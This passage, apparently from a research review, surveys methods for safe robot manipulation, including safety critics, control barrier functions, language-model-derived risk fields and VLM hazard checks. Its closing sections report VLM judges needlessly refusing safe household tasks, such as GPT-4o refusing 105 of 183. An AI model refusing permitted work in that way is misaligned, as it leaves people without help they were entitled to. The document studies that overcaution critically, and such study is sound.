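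Probing can also cause harm, which limits when it is worth doing. Suppose the robot's penalty is 100 for a spill, 10 for the time lost by carrying a mug slowly and level, and 0 for carrying it quickly, which tilts it. Without a probe, the robot should carry every mug slowly, for a penalty of 10 per mug. If it lifts each mug slightly first and hurries only with the light ones, its average penalty is 4.1 from slow trips plus 2.7 from spills, or 6.8 in total. The probe therefore reduces the average penalty by 3.2 per mug. But if the small lift itself spills coffee from more than about 11% of full mugs, the penalty for those spills exceeds that reduction.

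If the penalty for a spill were 1,000 instead, because the mug stands beside a laptop, the robot should carry even the light mugs slowly, since a 5% chance that the mug is full would be too high. The lift would then be pointless because it would no longer change what the robot does. Probing is most useful when the stakes are moderate. When they are very high and the robot has an action that is safe under either assumption, it should take that action without probing.

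Fragility is the hardest property to probe. Squeezing a peach lightly shows how stiff it is, which is a clue to how easily it bruises, but two glasses can feel identical until one cracks. The robot hand that Huang and colleagues trained did a kind of probing, but it could learn the "fragile" block's 3 N limit only by exceeding it or being told about it.

### What knowing the mass is worth

A robot working in a crowded cupboard has little chance to probe every object beforehand. Zheng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Extrinsic Dexterity in Cluttered Scenes via Dynamics-aware Policy Learning*, studied a robot that has to move one object through clutter by pushing, sliding and toppling it. To turn the object, the robot may have to lean it against a neighbour, which works if the neighbour is heavy but goes wrong if the neighbour is light.

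Their method, Dynamics-Aware Policy Learning, has two parts, a world model and a policy. The world model receives the scene as a cloud of points, each with a position, a velocity and the mass of the object it belongs to. It learns to predict each point's position and velocity after the robot's next action. The policy receives the world model's internal summary of the scene and learns by reinforcement learning in simulation. Its early attempts include many random collisions, which the world model uses to learn the effects of different kinds of contact. Alternating between improving the two parts raised the success rate from 61% to 72% in scenes with four objects.

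They also tried leaving out some of the physical information. The reward for success was lower the more the robot disturbed other objects, and it stayed the same in every version. The results for scenes with four objects were:

| What the world model receives | Success | Average shift of other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Positions only | 42% | 4.9 cm |
| Positions and velocities | 58% | 4.9 cm |
| Positions, velocities and masses | 72% | 2.6 cm |

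Adding mass to the policy's inputs nearly halved the disturbance. Song and colleagues showed that changing the reward alters which box a policy pushes, even when its inputs stay the same. This experiment kept the reward fixed and showed that changing what a policy knows alters how much disturbance it causes. This is fairly direct evidence that missing knowledge can cause unwanted contact. But the reward already discouraged disturbance, so the experiment doesn't show that knowing the mass would be enough by itself.

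In another test, Zheng and colleagues kept the layout of a scene but swapped the masses of two objects, a pie and a can of crisps. The robot braced the target against the pie when the pie was heavy and the can was light. After the swap, it avoided the pie and used the can instead. The researchers describe this in only one scene and give no success rates.

With twelve objects, the method succeeded in 45% of runs, twice as often as the best other learned policy. On a real arm it succeeded in 24 of 50 attempts, compared with 26 of 50 for people operating the arm remotely. The real robot relied on a VLM's estimates of mass from images instead of measuring mass by touch, and the researchers had trained the policy on noisy inputs so that rough estimates would be enough. This works when an object's appearance is a good guide to its mass. If a soup can is empty but looks full, the robot may try to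 brace an object against it even though it will slide away. Zheng and colleagues name better estimation during the task as future work. They measured how far objects moved, not whether anything broke, and tested only rigid objects.

### Removing actions that lead to failure

A robot that learns by trial and error can do less harm if something rules out the worst trials in advance. Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2016), in *Training Agents With Interactive Reinforcement Learning and Contextual Affordances*, added the robot's own state to the usual definition of affordance:

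effect = f(state, object, action)

A cup can be grasped, but not by a robot whose hands are full. Cruz and colleagues use the term "contextual affordance" for a possible action that depends on the robot's current state. They used contextual affordances to predict "failed states", from which the robot can no longer complete its task.

In one simulated task, a one-armed robot must wipe both halves of a table with a sponge, moving a cup out of the way as it does. The shortest solution takes 15 actions. The robot fails if, for example, it wipes the table with the cup in its hand, which may shatter the cup. A neural network receives the state, the object and the action, and outputs either the next state or −1 for a failure. At each step, the robot discards every action for which the output is −1 and chooses among the rest.

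Even with a penalty of 1 for failing, ordinary reinforcement learning reached the goal only a few times in the first 500 of 1,000 training episodes. Its success rate never got above about 35%, even with more training. With contextual affordances, no episode ended in failure, and the robot needed fewer than 100 episodes to get close to the shortest solution.

To give the network its knowledge of failure, Cruz and colleagues coded the failed states by hand and used an earlier run of ordinary reinforcement learning to collect the actions that led to them. The second robot avoided breaking cups because the first had already broken many, which does no real damage in simulation.

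A failed state also differs from harm. Trying to pick up a cup with a full hand counts as a failure here, although it may do no damage. An unsafe success doesn't count as a failure, so designers would have to add such outcomes to the list.

Listing every combination of state and action is manageable only in a very small world. The table task has 46 valid states. A later version, *Multi-modal Feedback for Affordance-driven Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2018), trained its network on all 371 combinations of 53 states and 7 actions. *Contextual Affordances for Safe Exploration in Robotic Scenarios* extends the idea to larger tables divided into squares, and its encoding needs 1,536 states for a row of three squares and 98,304 for a row of six. On the row of six, ordinary reinforcement learning failed to learn the task in 100,000 steps, while the version with contextual affordances reached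 an average reward of 0.75. Finishing the task earns a reward of 1, minus a small penalty for each step.

However, for these larger tables the researchers generated the failure predictions artificially, with 90% accuracy, instead of training a network to make them. If one dangerous action in ten gets past such a filter, a robot that considers twenty dangerous actions has an 88% chance of carrying out at least one. That may be acceptable for speeding up learning in simulation, but not for handling real glasses. In a real kitchen, the cup can also stand anywhere and at any angle, so no list of states would cover every case.

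### Safety critics and recovery policies

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list of failures with a learned estimate of how likely a failure is. The paper gives the example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If the robot knocks the carton over, someone has to wipe up the milk and fetch a new carton, and the robot learns nothing in the meantime.

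A safety critic is a network that estimates the chance of a future violation if the robot takes action a in state s and then continues as usual:

Q(s, a) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

Here cₜ is 1 if a violation occurs at step t and 0 otherwise, and the run ends at the first violation. With γ = 1, Q would be the probability that the robot ever commits a violation. A smaller γ gives more weight to violations that would happen sooner.

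At each step, the task policy proposes an action. If Q is at or below a threshold, the robot carries out that action. Otherwise, a second policy, the recovery policy, chooses an action that lowers Q. The task policy can therefore pursue reward alone, whereas under the damage penalties and cost limits described earlier it would have to trade reward against safety.

In one simulated test, a robot had to pull a red block out from among others without tipping any of them by 15° or more. In the best-performing version, γ was 0.85 and the threshold was 0.35. If a block is certain to topple in six steps, Q is 0.85⁶, or about 0.38, and the recovery policy takes over. At seven steps, Q is 0.32 and the task policy stays in control. But an action with a 30% chance of toppling a block at the next step and no risk afterwards has a Q of only 0.26, so the robot would go ahead. That risk is acceptable for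 wooden blocks, but for milk the threshold would have to be much lower, and the recovery policy would take over more often.

When the recovery policy takes over, the task policy's training data still includes the action the task policy proposed, along with what happened next. The task policy can then learn that such proposals don't get it closer to the goal. Without this step, the robot rarely completed the task.

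The critic needs examples of failure before the robot starts learning, and the researchers produced these on purpose. In the block task, they steered the gripper towards the red block and added random noise to its movements when it got close, so that it would probably knock something over. They recorded 20,000 steps, 363 of which contained a violation. Training without this data worked much worse. But 1,000 steps worked about as well as 20,000, and would include only about 18 violations if these were equally common in the smaller set. A few deliberate failures with cheap objects may therefore be enough, at least for blocks in a fixed layout.

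Thananjeyan and colleagues also tested the method on a real surgical robot used for research, which had to guide its tool to a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. They first drove the tool into the obstacles repeatedly, and 649 of the 6,000 recorded steps contained violations. They could do this because the obstacles were made for the experiment, but nobody would collect data that way with the delicate objects such a robot might eventually handle.

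The measure of performance is the number of successes divided by the number of violations during training. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation and 3 times higher on the real robot, where it was compared with fewer methods. The other methods in simulation included one with a fixed penalty and several with a Lagrange multiplier. The ratio treats 1,000 successes with 100 violations as equal to 10 successes with one. This doesn't matter in the block task, because the best version of Recovery RL had both the most successes and the fewest violations.

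In the block task, about 98% of the remaining violations happened while the recovery policy was already in control. The critic had detected the danger, but either too late or in a situation where the recovery policy couldn't stop the block from falling, so this robot needs better control or an earlier warning. On the real surgical robot, the recovery policy was not active during any of the collisions, which means that the critic had missed the danger and needs to be improved. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that where recovery is hard to learn, the critic's warning could be used to summon a person instead.

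Like the failure predictions in the table task, the critic gives each action a single judgement based on its predicted consequences. A filter built on a world model instead predicts the outcome, so people can change the definition of harm without collecting data from new accidents.

### Rehearsing in generated scenes

Some accidents are too dangerous to stage even once, such as pouring water over a live power strip. Ni, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t Let Your Robot be Harmful*, had a robot's planner practise on imaginary ones. Their method, Safety-as-policy, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model that takes text and images, and works in rounds:

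1. GPT-4o describes a dangerous scene and an ordinary instruction, such as moving a knife to the side of a chopping board while a child is in the kitchen. It has the earlier scenes in its prompt, so that it doesn't repeat them.
2. An image generator, DALL·E 3, draws the scene.
3. GPT-4o writes a program for the robot to follow the instruction.
4. GPT-4o predicts what would happen if the robot ran that program.
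5. GPT-4o adds what it has learned to a list of written lessons, such as keeping liquids away from electronic devices.

After ten rounds, the list becomes part of the prompt for real tasks. Training doesn't change the model itself. Ni and colleagues call the part that generates scenes a world model, although a separate step predicts what follows from an action.

SafeBox, created for these tests, is a set of 100 generated scenes with instructions that are risky in context. It covers electrical hazards, fire and chemicals, and danger to people. The tests also included ten tasks on a real arm, each run 50 times. One comparison method, "filter and retry", checks each program for danger and rewrites it if necessary, but has no list of lessons. A run counts as a success only if the robot completes the task safely.

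| Method | SafeBox: safe | SafeBox: success | Real arm: safe | Real arm: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V(ision) for Robotics | 3% | 3% | 15% | 10% |
| Filter and retry | 5% | 3% | 19% | 17% |
| Safety-as-policy | 37% | 27% | 75% | 70% |

In one of the real tasks, someone asked the robot to heat food that was in a steel bowl. It moved the food to a ceramic bowl before putting it in the microwave. In another, it declined to cut open a battery and called for help.

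If the robot asks a person to take over before anything goes wrong, the run counts as both safe and completed, so a robot that did nothing but ask for help would score 100% on both measures. Ni and colleagues also assigned each run a cost, which is 10,000 if the robot fails or calls for help and otherwise depends on what it does. The average cost on the real arm was 5,274, so at most 53% of the runs can have ended in failure or a call for help. The robot therefore completed at least 47% of the runs safely by itself, compared with at most 17% for filter and retry. This is an improvement even if 70% overstates what the robot can do alone.

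GPT-4o also judged the SafeBox runs, so its ratings could have been biased towards its own lessons. Ten volunteers who also rated Safety-as-policy's runs arrived at almost the same safety rate, 38%. A bigger concern is that GPT-4o generates the practice scenes and predicts their consequences, so the robot never rehearses dangers outside the model's knowledge. The robot did worst in scenes involving people, acting safely in only 18% of them.

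Varying the scenes and building up the lessons gradually both improved safety. The safety rate fell to 16% with a fixed set of scenes and to 12% when GPT-4o wrote all its lessons at once. With a list of lessons written by people, it was 28%.

A lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain these results. Every fact in the lessons came from GPT-4o, and the comparison methods used the same model and were warned that the scene might be dangerous. GPT-4o could already state that water is dangerous near power strips, but it wrote programs that didn't account for this until the lesson was in its prompt. Newer models may need less prompting, so the comparison methods' low scores may not be typical of current systems.

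The lessons also lack quantities. "Keep liquids away from electronics" helps a robot decide to move the laptop first, but not how hard to grip it or how far a full mug can tilt. The robot still has to estimate these from appearance, touch or practice.

### Steps that cannot be undone

Trial and error works best when the robot can put things back and try again. Thananjeyan and colleagues describe earlier methods, including one from 2018 called Leave No Trace, that train a reset policy alongside the task policy. The reset policy learns to return objects to their starting positions, and the task policy learns only behaviour that the reset policy can reverse. A robot practising with a mug would learn to put it back on the shelf after each attempt, and would avoid pushing it off the table because the robot couldn't get it back.

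This saves people from tidying up after every attempt, but it is also restrictive. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that a full reset can be impractical or inefficient, so their recovery policy only has to reach a safe state nearby. Some useful tasks, such as cracking an egg or pouring out a drink, can't be reset at all. If the reset policy measures success by where objects are, a cracked mug back on its shelf counts as a successful reset. The reset policy must also learn from its own mistakes, some of which will break things.

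Irreversible steps also limit the other methods. A robot can correct a wrong guess about a mug's weight while the mug is still on the table, but not once it has slipped out of the gripper. Probing must leave the object as it was, so it can't include opening a sealed parcel to see what is inside. A robot can fail repeatedly in rehearsal, but its first real attempt may be irreversible. In each case, it makes sense for the robot to take the reversible steps first and require stronger evidence before the irreversible one.

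That evidence can take a long time to collect. To be 95% confident that its robot cracks fewer than one wine glass in a hundred, a company would need the robot to lift about 300 glasses without cracking any, because a robot that cracks exactly 1% has a 5% chance of getting through 300 lifts by luck. Few households have that many glasses. A company with many robots could combine their records, as long as the glasses, grippers and tables are similar enough for one robot's lifts to count as evidence about another's.

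## Hazards that arise between two objects

Many hazards depend on a pair of objects and a task, not on either object alone. A robot could learn how much a mug weighs and how easily a laptop scratches without learning that coffee ruins laptops. Carrying an open cup of coffee over a laptop is hazardous, but the robot could safely carry a dry sponge along the same path. Direction can matter too, since a lit candle is more dangerous below a balloon than beside it.

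Too many pairs of objects are hazardous together for a programmer to list them all. One early solution was for robots to learn these hazards from users. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) had people correct the paths a robot proposed, for example by moving one point of a knife's path away from a flower. The robot used these corrections to learn how to score paths, and the scores could reflect preferences such as carrying heavy items around fragile ones instead of over them. A few corrections were enough for each task, but someone had to notice the problem and correct it.

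### Keep-out regions from a language model

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes this knowledge from a language model instead. The system builds a 3D map of the scene from 50 to 200 images and labels each object in text. It then queries GPT-4o about the object in the gripper and each object in the scene. For a cup of water and a laptop, GPT-4o returns that the cup must not go above the laptop and that the arm should move cautiously near the laptop. In response to a separate query, it returns that the cup must stay upright.

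The researchers compared GPT-4o's answers with a test set of more than 50 correct constraints. When they asked for all the constraints at once, GPT-4o found 78% of the correct ones, but only 29% of those it named were correct. Asking about one pair of objects at a time raised these figures to 99% and 60%. In a scene with 50 real constraints, asking pair by pair would find almost all of them and add about 33 unnecessary ones. The researchers adjusted the prompt until it did well on this test set, so it may do worse on new objects.

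The system then converts each unsafe relation into a region that the gripper must not enter. For "above", it copies the 3D points of the laptop, moves the copy up beyond the arm's reach and fits a smooth shape around both sets of points, which creates a column of forbidden space over the laptop. The system has 12 relations, including "under" and "around", each with its own way of constructing the region.

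### Control barrier functions

To keep the arm out of these regions, Brunke and colleagues use a control barrier function. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, start with a function h(x) of the robot's state x that is positive in safe states, zero on the boundary and negative in unsafe ones. It is a control barrier function if the robot always has some action u that satisfies

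ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The inequality limits how fast the robot may approach the boundary, and the limit becomes stricter as the robot gets closer.

Suppose h is the distance from the cup to the column above the laptop, and α(h) = 2h, with distances in metres and time in seconds. At 20 cm, the cup may approach at up to 0.4 m/s. At 5 cm the limit is 0.1 m/s, and at the boundary it is zero. A cup that starts 20 cm away and always moves at the limit is still 2.7 cm away after one second and never reaches the column. If an error puts the cup inside the column, h is negative and the inequality requires the arm to move the cup back out.

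At each step, a safety filter takes the action commanded by the policy or a human operator and finds the closest action that satisfies the inequality. If the cup is 5 cm from the column and the command is to move towards the column at 0.3 m/s and sideways at 0.2 m/s, the filter reduces the speed towards the column to 0.1 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. To make the robot more cautious, Brunke and colleagues use a smaller α. In one demonstration they divided it by four, so the arm could approach the boundary only a quarter as fast.

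They tested the filter on a real arm that a person steered remotely. The table shows the average percentage of time steps that broke any constraint, for some of their combinations of object and scene:

| Held object | Scene | No filter | Collision filter | Full filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry sponge | Books | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Cup of water | Laptop and books | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Lit candle | Balloons and paper towel | 50% | 50% | 0% |
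| Knife | Balloons and paper towel | 49% | 31% | 0% |

Preventing collisions was enough for the sponge but not for the other three. In a separate study in which people moved a bottle, the filter didn't slow them down. They completed 132 tasks an hour with it and 120 without it.

The zeros show that the filter enforces the constraints it receives, but those constraints may be wrong. Ames and colleagues prove that a robot that starts in the safe set and obeys the inequality will stay in that set, but the proof takes h as given. If GPT-4o's output omits the laptop, or the map places it 20 cm too far left, the arm can satisfy every inequality and still carry coffee over the keyboard. GPT-4o also receives only the labels, so it has no information about whether a "cup" stands safely or half over the edge of a shelf.

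*Safe Manipulation via Task-Relevant Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Saxena, Bajcsy and Kroemer) argues that someone must design a barrier by hand for each type of constraint, and that enforcing all the constraints at once is impractical in clutter. In the paper's system, a vision-language model picks the few objects that currently matter and decides what contact each one tolerates. For example, the robot may brush against a soft toy but not touch a mug.

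### Risk that falls with distance

A keep-out region has a sharp edge. Carrying a cup one centimetre outside it counts as safe, and one centimetre inside counts as a violation. Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, instead give each pair of objects a score that changes gradually with distance. They call it viability, and a higher viability means less risk. For a pair of objects φ at distance d, it is

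v(d, φ) = P(distance < d | safe, φ) × P(safe | φ)

The first factor, the likelihood, comes from videos of people. It is the share of safe handling in which the two objects were less than d apart. If people almost never bring a cup within 10 cm of a laptop, the likelihood at 10 cm is close to zero. The second factor, the prior, is the probability that the pair is safe regardless of distance.

The researchers trained the likelihood on just seven videos, each 30 seconds to two minutes long, of a person moving one object safely around another. A neural network learned to use the two objects' appearance to predict the distances, so it could also make predictions for objects that weren't in the videos. For the prior, a language model rated about 60,000 pairs, made from 338 kinds of household object, on a scale from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe). It also gave a reason for each rating, such as spillage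 or fire. Nobody had to record an accident for this method, whereas some other safety filters learn from examples of failure.

If the prior is zero, the product is zero at every distance, and the robot could never carry the cup anywhere near the laptop, even several metres away. Chen and colleagues therefore raise the prior with distance, replacing P(safe | φ) with

1 − e^(−0.5d) × (1 − P(safe | φ))

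where d is in metres.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that the prior for a cup and a laptop is 0.2, and that people who handle cups safely are within 10 cm of the laptop 5% of the time and within 40 cm 60% of the time.

| Distance | Likelihood | Adjusted prior | Viability | Above 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.01 | no |
| 0.4 m | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.21 | yes |

In their robot experiments, Chen and colleagues kept the held object far enough away for viability to be at least 0.1. In this example, that distance is about 26 cm if the likelihood rises evenly between the two distances. The threshold is a choice because viability only ranks situations; a viability of 0.21, for instance, doesn't mean that the coffee has a 79% chance of spilling.

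Most of the difference between the two rows comes from the likelihood, which rises twelvefold, while the adjusted prior rises by less than 50%. The width of the safety margin at tabletop distances therefore depends heavily on what the network learned from seven videos.

Fourteen people rated how risky the resulting paths were in 16 robot experiments, which gave 224 ratings for each method. The comparison included paths that a person steered and paths from two learned policies, the VLA model GR00T and a diffusion policy. Both policies were trained on about 30 careful demonstrations.

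| Method | Best rating | One of the two best ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Risk field with a path planner | 60% | 88% |
| Person steering the robot | 28% | 85% |
| Diffusion policy | 6% | 13% |
| GR00T | 6% | 14% |

The risk field clearly did better than the learned policies, but the comparison favours it because the planner received an explicit distance to keep, while the policies had to infer one from few demonstrations. The ratings also measured only risk, so a planner that takes wide detours could score better than a person and still be less useful.

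### Does distance depend on the type of object?

The formula for viability leaves out part of Bayes' rule. In full, the probability that a pair is safe at a distance below d is

P(safe | distance < d, φ) = P(distance < d | safe, φ) × P(safe | φ) / P(distance < d | φ)

The denominator is how often the two objects are that close together, whether or not it is safe. Estimating it would require recordings of unsafe handling. Chen and colleagues assume that it is the same for every pair, so dropping it doesn't change how the pairs rank at a given distance.

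The assumption is false in a home, where knives are often near chopping boards and books are seldom near plates. Suppose a knife and a board are within 10 cm of each other half the time, whether or not the handling is safe, and the pair has a prior probability of safety of 0.6. For a book and a plate, the figures are 5% and 0.9. With the denominator, the probability of safety equals the prior, so the book and plate are safer. Without it, and ignoring the small adjustment for distance, the knife and board score 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, while the book and plate score 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. The book and plate fall below the threshold only because people rarely put them next to each other.

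Chen and colleagues reply that such habits come from particular tasks or from people's wish to be safe, and that a robot arm can move an object anywhere in its workspace. This defence is reasonable for their own data, because the person did the same kind of task in all seven videos, so kitchen habits had little influence on the distances. The defence would be much weaker if someone trained the likelihood on ordinary household videos, the obvious way to get more data.

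The field also treats the two objects as interchangeable and depends only on the distance between them. A cup 20 cm beside a laptop therefore gets the same viability as a cup 20 cm above it. A pair that is generally dangerous may also be acceptable in a particular task. The project page for *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* gives the example of an electric pressure cooker, which a person has to fill with water even though water and electrical devices are normally a bad combination.

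### Refusing or rerouting

Neither of these systems determines whether the robot should attempt the task. In a kitchen test, Brunke and colleagues' filter stopped a learned policy from putting a metal cup into a microwave. But a filter only blocks the motion, so the policy may keep commanding the robot to push the cup through the door.

In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model (VLM) first uses the instruction and one image of the scene to decide whether the task would lead to harm whatever path the robot takes. If so, the robot refuses. Otherwise, the VLM lists the avoidable hazards, giving for each the object that moves, the object it endangers, the type of hazard and the relation to avoid. For a cup of coffee that could spill on a laptop, this is (cup, laptop, spill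 hazard, avoid above). The relation must be above, below, inside, between or collision.

The VLM gives its answer by calling one of a fixed set of functions, such as "avoid_above", with the names of the two objects as inputs. The researchers call these functions a toolset. Because the answer always has the same form, the rest of the system can convert it into a 3D risk field without interpreting free text:

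1. A segmentation model finds the pixels that belong to the laptop, and a depth camera gives their positions in space.
2. For "avoid above", the system extends these points upwards into a pillar.
3. It counts the points in each small cube of space and smooths the counts, which gives a density ρ(x) at every position x.
4. It converts the density into a value Γ(x), which is 1 on the surface of the hazardous region, below 1 inside and above 1 outside.

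The conversion is

Γ(x) = 1 + ln(ρ_ref / ρ(x)) / κ

where ρ_ref is the density at the surface and κ sets how far the field reaches. With κ = 2, a position with a tenth of the surface density has Γ = 2.15, and one with twice the surface density has Γ = 0.65. The system evaluates Γ at points all over a box around the cup and uses the lowest value, so the cup's edge can't enter the pillar unnoticed while its centre is still outside. A controller designed for avoiding solid obstacles then bends the arm's path around the region. Unlike the filter of Brunke and colleagues, this method doesn't need to fit a simple shape to the laptop.

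In simulation, the researchers tested three tasks with an avoidable hazard and a harmless version of each. Across all six, their method completed the task safely in an average of 81.4% of runs, compared with 51.7% for plain obstacle avoidance. These averages understate the difference on the hazardous versions, because plain obstacle avoidance scored 100% on the harmless ones.

| Task | Plain obstacle avoidance | Risk field |
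|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer in a scene with a plant | 0% | 80% |
| Move a coffee cup next to a laptop | 10% | 60% |
| Move a raw steak that may drip | 0% | 58% |
| Average of the three harmless versions | 100% | 97% |

On the three hazardous tasks alone, the averages are 66% and 3%, so about a third of the hazardous runs still ended in failure or a violation. With the steak, the robot completed 76% of runs but only 58% safely.

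Two other versions of the system worked without the image. One received only the instruction, and the other also received a written description of the scene. On the hazardous tasks, they achieved safe success in 16% and 2% of runs, respectively. Better information about the scene therefore made a large difference, without any change to a reward. But when Luo and colleagues named the hazard in the instruction, safe success fell. Their policy had to turn the words into a different motion itself, whereas this system has a separate module for that. Knowledge of a hazard seems to be much more useful to a robot that has a reliable way of acting on it.

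The trials on a real arm had only five runs per scene. The robot moved the cup safely in all five runs and the steak in four, while plain obstacle avoidance succeeded in one of five in each scene. The robot also refused all five requests to put a fork in a toaster. Five successes out of five is encouraging, but a system that is safe only 55% of the time would still succeed in all five runs about one time in twenty.

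### When the robot refuses too much

A test of refusal has to include tasks that the robot should accept. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues used 96 runs in which the robot should refuse and 183 in which it should not. Every version of their system refused all 96. They differed in how often they refused the rest:

| What the VLM receives | Needless refusals, out of 183 |
|---|---|
| Instruction | 105 |
| Instruction and written scene description | 141 |
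| Instruction and image | 127 |
| Instruction, written description and toolset | 54 |
| Instruction, image and toolset | 0 |

The image eliminated needless refusals when combined with the toolset, but didn't help by itself. The toolset may have been necessary because it lets the VLM report a hazard without rejecting the task.

The other 96 runs, on which the VLM scored perfectly, covered only three tasks: putting a metal cup in a microwave, putting a fork in a toaster, and pouring soap into a mug that someone wants to drink from. The VLM could reject all three from the instruction alone, so the score doesn't show that it can spot a task that is unacceptable only because of something in the image. The microwave instruction also didn't mention heating, so the person might only have wanted to store the cup.

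All of these runs used GPT-4o, which the researchers chose partly for its low cost. In a preliminary test, they compared seven VLMs, each with an ordinary prompt and with the toolset. F1 combines the share of real hazards that a model finds with the share of its reported hazards that are real, and 100 is a perfect score. In each cell, the first figure is for the prompt and the second for the toolset:

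| Model | F1 | Missed hazards (%) | Needless refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.8 → 86.2 | 25.0 → 7.5 | 79.8 → 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.2 → 38.1 | 73.9 → 60.3 | 25.6 → 9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.6 → 77.3 | 27.0 → 23.9 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-6 | 93.4 → 96.2 | 2.5 → 3.8 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.6 → 89.5 | 6.3 → 10.8 | 0 → 1.6 |
| Gemini ER 2 | 91.1 → 73.8 | 13.2 → 41.5 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3 → 86.6 | 0.7 → 23.6 | 10.9 → 0.8 |

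The toolset raised F1 for five models and lowered it for both Gemini models. It also made four of the seven miss more hazards. Gemini 3.1 Pro with an ordinary prompt had the highest F1 overall. Four models never refused needlessly with an ordinary prompt, so the 105 refusals out of 183 reflect GPT-4o more than VLMs in general. For a newer model, the main benefit of the toolset may be an answer that the rest of the system can use, and the system's designers should check whether the toolset makes the model miss more hazards.

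### Scenes that change

Sosa Guzmán and colleagues take one image before the robot moves, so the risk field won't include a phone that someone puts on the desk afterward. Brunke and colleagues likewise assume that nothing moves except what the robot moves.

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a system that infers unsafe regions from live images. CORE is for robots that drive or walk, not for arms. It uses a vision-language model to describe safe and unsafe places in the camera image with four relations: on, near, around and between. For example, the model may mark the area around a wet-floor sign as unsafe, or the gap between two traffic cones, even though the robot could fit through it.

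CORE finds these areas in the image and projects them onto a grid map of the floor. It counts how many observations marked each square safe or unsafe, and treats the square as safe if at least half marked it safe. The distance to the edge of the safe area serves as h in a control barrier function.

CORE behaved correctly in 95% of 60 simulated trials, half of which directed the robot towards an unsafe area. A version with safety rules that a language model had written beforehand scored 55%, and one that only avoided obstacles scored 50%. On a real four-legged robot, CORE was correct in 87% of 30 trials. Most failures on the real robot came from misjudging where a hazard was or not detecting it, rather than from misunderstanding what was dangerous.

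CORE's main weakness is speed. Its VLM takes about four seconds to analyse an image, and in some failures it detected the hazard too late. The safety guarantee assumes that the robot is never already inside an area when CORE marks it as unsafe. Ravichandran and colleagues use this assumption and their measurements of how often the VLM detects hazards to calculate that at least 90% of journeys will be safe. The calculation starts from a safe area four metres in radius, which an arm at a desk does not have. At 20 cm/s, the arm moves 80 cm in four seconds, far enough to carry a cup across a laptop.

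CORE also marks the same unsafe regions in a scene whatever the robot's task, as Sosa Guzmán and colleagues point out. That works for a wet floor, but a robot arm needs different regions when it holds a cup than when it holds a sponge. An arm could combine the two approaches by listing the hazards for the held object at the start and checking for new objects as it moves, but this check would have to be much faster than CORE's.

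### Relations that are not on the list

A fixed list of relations makes it easy to turn words into regions, but it misses hazards that the listed relations don't describe. It can also forbid a position even when another object reduces the risk. If a shelf stands between a cup and the laptop below it, "avoid above" still forbids the cup's position, although the shelf would catch most of a spill.

Lee, Guo and Kavraki (2026), in *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation*, replace the list with numbers. For each pair of objects, a language or vision-language model gives six weights between 0 and 1, one for each direction (left, right, front, back, above and below), and a distance σ over which the risk fades. They then measure the distance between the objects along the shortest path through free space, d_free, as well as in a straight line, d_line. For ordinary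 risks, the cost is approximately

V = 50 × w × (d_line / d_free) × exp(−d_free² / 2σ²)

where w is the weight for the direction. Suppose w is 0.8 for a cup above a laptop, σ is 20 cm, and the cup is 30 cm above. With nothing in between, the cost is about 13. If a shelf makes the shortest free path 60 cm long, the cost falls to about 0.2. A weight very close to 1 produces a far higher cost, up to a million, so that the planner almost always goes another way.

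In three simulated household scenes, planning with this field reduced the robot's exposure to hazards compared with planning that only avoided collisions. For the tests of the field's shape, the researchers supplied the objects' identities and positions, so those tests don't show how well the field works when a camera misses an object. Harm also doesn't always follow the shortest free path, since water can drip through a wire shelf and heat can pass through a thin metal one.

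None of these systems accounts well for hazards that grow with exposure or depend on earlier actions. A plastic spatula can touch a hot pan briefly but shouldn't lie in it for ten minutes, and a chopping board is safe for salad until someone puts raw chicken on it. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues list both kinds of hazard as future work.

### Missed hazards and needless refusals

In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether policies carry out hazardous instructions, but their work also provides independent evidence on how well VLMs judge these hazards. They built pairs of simulated tasks that need the same movement but differ in one object, such as putting a power bank on a tray, which is safe, or on a stovetop, which is not. They then had a VLM judge whether the robot should go ahead.

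Given the instruction and an image, the model Qwen3-VL-32B caught every electrical and fire hazard and 73% of the chemical ones. It caught none of the property hazards, which involve the loss of belongings, such as throwing away a wallet or a ring. This may be because dropping a ring into a bin involves no physical danger, so recognizing the hazard requires knowledge of what people value.

The image reduced needless refusals, as it did for Sosa Guzmán and colleagues when they also used the toolset, but it made the judge miss more hazards:

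| Judge | What it receives | Hazards caught | Safe tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Instruction | 100% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Instruction and image | 87% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Instruction | 92% | 25% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Instruction and image | 83% | 14% |

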